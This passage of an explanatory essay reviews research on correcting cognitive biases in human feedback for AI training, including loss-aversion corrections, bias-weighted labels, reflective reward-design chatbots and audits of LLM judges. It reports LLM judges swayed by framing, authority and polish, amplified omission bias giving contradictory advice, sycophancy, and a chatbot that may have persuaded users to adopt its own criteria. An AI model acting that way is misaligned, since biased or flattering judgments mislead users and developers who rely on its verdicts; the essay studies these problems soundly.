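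However, the test doesn't show that a correction with average parameters is right for a particular person. The next table compares the two possible errors for different values of the commuter's own λ, assuming that she weighs probabilities in the usual way.

| Her actual λ | Her actual utility | Error if the assistant keeps 0.90 | Error if it corrects to 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
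| 1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 1.31 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 2.25 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0 |

The standard correction brings the assistant closer to the user's true utilities only if the user's loss-aversion coefficient, λ, is above about 1.2. It would therefore do more harm than good for the roughly half of US adults whom Chapman and colleagues classed as loss tolerant. Measuring each user's λ first would help, but the assistant would have to repeat the measurement. Bleichrodt and colleagues meant the correction for cases where nobody can go back and discuss the answers with the person, but an assistant that talks to its user every day usually can.

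### Giving suspect answers less weight

A developer can also leave the answers as they are and make the system trust some of them less. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, by Horter, Markham and colleagues, gives every comparison its own rationality parameter. An AI judge first estimates D, the probability that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The parameter is then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D))),

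where θ is the level of suspicion at which β has fallen to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls.

With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, a choice with a D of 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.9 gets a β of 0.018. When two answers start with equal rewards, each label's influence on the reward is proportional to its β, so one trusted label counts about 18 times as much as three suspect labels together (0.95 against 3 × 0.018). Using a single β for all the labels changes the scale of the rewards, but three biased labels still outweigh one unbiased label.

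Horter and colleagues tested the method mainly on CogBias, a collection of multiple-choice problems about cognitive biases. They removed one bias, stereotyping, which left 29. Each problem had an unbiased answer and a biased one, and the training data marked the biased answer as better three times out of four. The researchers trained a small language model, Mistral 7B, on these data and tested it on 2,900 new problems.

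| Model | Unbiased answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% |
| Trained with a fixed β | About 2% |
| Trained with β adjusted for suspected bias | 67.6% |

The fixed-β models show that optimisation can turn a 75% majority for the biased answer into almost complete bias. The adjusted model did better than the untrained one even though most of its training labels were wrong. It gave 53.5% unbiased answers when trained on five biased labels for every unbiased one, and 82.7% when trained on equal numbers. A second model, Qwen3 8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0%. There was also an improvement over the untrained model on a smaller dataset, but it wasn't significant, and the test set had only 21 questions.

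How well the correction worked depended on whether the judge could detect the bias. For the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the adjusted model's share of unbiased answers was at least 80 percentage points higher than the fixed-β model's. For the four biases where the judge's accuracy was close to chance, the gain was at most one percentage point.

The researchers simulated the biased labels without human annotators, and each problem had an answer they could treat as correct. Besides scoring the system against these answers, they used them to choose k and θ, based on how well the system separated correct choices from biased ones. For each bias, they also used 20 problems with known answers to find where the judge's verdicts were backwards, then reversed its verdicts there. A developer who asks how much risk is acceptable in an epidemic has no known answers with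 which to make these adjustments.

In the disease problem, the correction could replace each framing effect with its opposite. Suppose a developer uses only the wording about lives saved, and the judge, drawing on research on framing, gives the certain programme a D of 0.9 and the gamble a D of 0.2. The 72% who chose the certain programme then have a combined influence of 72 × 0.018 = 1.3, and the 28% who gambled have 28 × 0.95 = 26.6, so the system learns to gamble. If the developer uses only the wording about deaths, the same procedure discounts the gamblers, and the system learns to choose the certain programme.

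Using both wordings equally often avoids the worst of this. If the wording never pushes anyone in the opposite direction from usual, the 28% who gamble when they read about lives saved would gamble under either description, and the 22% who choose the certain programme when they read about deaths would always choose it. The method then relies mostly on people whose answers don't depend on the wording. That is reasonable, but it lets those people decide for the other 50%. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the danger of paternalism, but say they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running experiments have found people to be less rational. For the disease problem, those experiments don't show which programme people should choose.

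### Learning the rules people use

Cousins and colleagues changed the model of the person instead of the weight given to her answers. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, starts from the observation that people simplify. Someone comparing two kidney patients may care whether each has any dependent children but not how many. A model that gives every child the same weight will misrepresent her choices, because it treats the difference between no children and one as equal to the difference between two and three.

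Cousins and colleagues' models use a person's choices to learn a rule for each feature, such as "any children or none". They apply these rules, then combine the results with a fixed formula such as Bradley–Terry. In a kidney allocation task, the models predicted people's choices at least as accurately as earlier ones, and people could read the rules.

A faithful model of a decision also reproduces any bias in it. The woman who ignores the number of children may think that it shouldn't matter, or she may have taken a shortcut because eight features are too many to weigh at once. Her choices fit both explanations, so a developer can't tell from the model whether to keep the rule. But because the rule is readable, the developer can show it to her and ask whether she endorses it, which wouldn't work with a long list of reward numbers.

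### Helping people reflect

If people construct their preferences while answering, a developer might try to help them do it well. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) presents a chatbot that asks people to define a value. In the first study, 21 people decided what counts as respectful behaviour in a game where characters pick apples and each owns an orchard.

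A participant saw a few examples and said whether the main character had behaved respectfully in each, and why. The chatbot guessed her criteria, such as whether the character stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others, such as whether it picked up rubbish. She could then revise her explanations. Finally, the chatbot asked about the case it was least sure of, much as the coffee-carrying robot asked about features its teacher had neglected. A language model used the whole conversation to judge new cases on her behalf.

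The second study had nine participants, who decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. In both studies, people labelled 50 cases after the conversation, and the researchers used 20 of them as a test. Guessing would score about 50%.

| | Respect (21 people) | Self-driving car (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| With reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Same kind of system without it | 59% | 53% |
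| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Small neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The dialogue helped most when people disagreed. Participants used 12 different criteria for respect, and only one pair used the same set, so a model trained on their pooled labels did no better than chance. People agreed more about the car, and there an ordinary neural network trained on 30 labels per person beat the dialogue by 14 percentage points. The dialogue used only about six examples, so it may still be the better choice when labels are scarce. The 12-point gain from dialogue in the second study is uncertain (95% confidence interval 4 to 27 points).

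It is also unclear how much of the gain came from reflection. Only seven of the 21 people in the first study, and one of the nine in the second, went back to revise their explanations. An earlier version of the paper, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), reports the same scores but describes the system without dialogue differently. In that description, the system received only what people had written before the chatbot's suggestions. The full system also had later examples, so some of the improvement may reflect the extra information.

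A deeper problem is that people labelled the test cases after talking to the chatbot. In interviews, several said that its suggestions had changed their idea of respect, and some had started to consider things they hadn't before. The chatbot may have reminded them of forgotten objectives, as Bond and colleagues' master list did. It may also have persuaded them to adopt its criteria, which would make their later labels easier to predict. Blair and colleagues treat the changes as refinement. Labels from a comparison group that hadn't used the chatbot would have helped to test that interpretation.

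### Replacing people with AI judges

AI judges are cheap and don't get tired, so developers often use them instead of people to compare answers. This removes a bias only if the judge doesn't share it. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on moral dilemmas. The models showed a stronger omission bias, which is a tendency to favour doing nothing even when acting would do more good.

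Most of the models also tended to answer "no", which people didn't. This tendency creates a framing effect in the model's own advice, because it might tell someone not to report a colleague's fraud when she asks "Should I report it?" and not to keep quiet when she asks "Should I keep quiet?" Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and traced both biases mainly to that training. The models they tested are no longer current, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a model trained on human feedback is a neutral check on that feedback.

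Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, tested framing more broadly, with about 24,000 decisions about moral dilemmas, medical priorities, court cases and conflicting obligations. They rewrote each decision to stress different values, stress short-term or long-term consequences, or make an option more vivid. They also made plain paraphrases to measure how often a model's choice changes when only the wording does. The ranges below cover three small models.

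| Rewriting | Decisions that changed | Decisions that changed after a plain paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Stresses different values | 36.3–47.2% | 18.0–21.5% |
| Stresses short or long term | 23.0–37.9% | 15.9–23.3% |
| More vivid | 8.6–17.4% | 11.3–18.5% |

The 28.6% figure in the paper's abstract is the average for one model, Llama 3.1. The other two averaged 21.9% and 32.3%. Vividness, the change closest to availability, had no more effect than paraphrasing. Not all of the larger effects are framing effects in the strict sense. One rewriting turns a post with a harmful ideology into "a contested idea raising an open debate". These descriptions aren't equivalent, so a judge might reasonably treat them differently.

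Instructing the models to evaluate objectively raised the share of decisions that changed after rewriting to between 50.7% and 53.1%. With two options to choose from, that is about the share one would expect if the answers before and after rewriting were unrelated, so the instruction may have disrupted the models' decisions in general rather than made them more sensitive to framing. Telling Lord and colleagues' participants to be objective didn't help either.

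Hwang and colleagues had more success by altering the models' internal calculations. They pushed these calculations in a direction derived from each model's description of its own values, and removed the directions most affected by vividness and time. This lowered the average share of changed decisions to between 13.2% and 21.1%. The method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models usually don't have. It also makes a model more consistent with its own values, which may differ from those of the people it stands in for.

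LLM judges also respond to signs of authority and polish. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured 12 biases, including authority bias, and found that even strong judges remained highly susceptible to several. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) started from human judgments, rather than a ready-made list, to look for biases. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, the researchers used 1,830 cases where people and models clearly disagreed and rewrote answers to see what changed the models' verdicts.

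| Change to an answer | Average share of verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

The 28.6% for lists is unrelated to the identical figure for Llama 3.1. Professional tone and jargon are the features most likely to make a text sound authoritative, but some of these reversals may come from the rewriting itself. Hwang and colleagues' plain paraphrases changed 11% to 23% of decisions, though in other models and on other tasks. EconoTimes also reports that a statistical adjustment corrected about 31.8% of the shifts caused by bias without retraining the judges, leaving about two thirds uncorrected.

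A second model can check the first model's reasoning for bias before giving the final verdict. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models and four biases. A model's resistance to bias didn't predict how well it caught bias in others. Kimi K2.5 was the most resistant on several biases but did poorly at auditing another model's biased reasoning. GPT-4o was the best auditor for authority bias and two other biases, and GLM-5 was the best for sycophancy.

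A developer who uses this method has to know which bias to expect before choosing an auditor. Wang and colleagues compared the auditors on factual questions, so they could check both verdicts against a correct answer to see whether the second was better. On a question about acceptable risk, the developer could see that the auditor had changed the verdict but not whether the new verdict was better.
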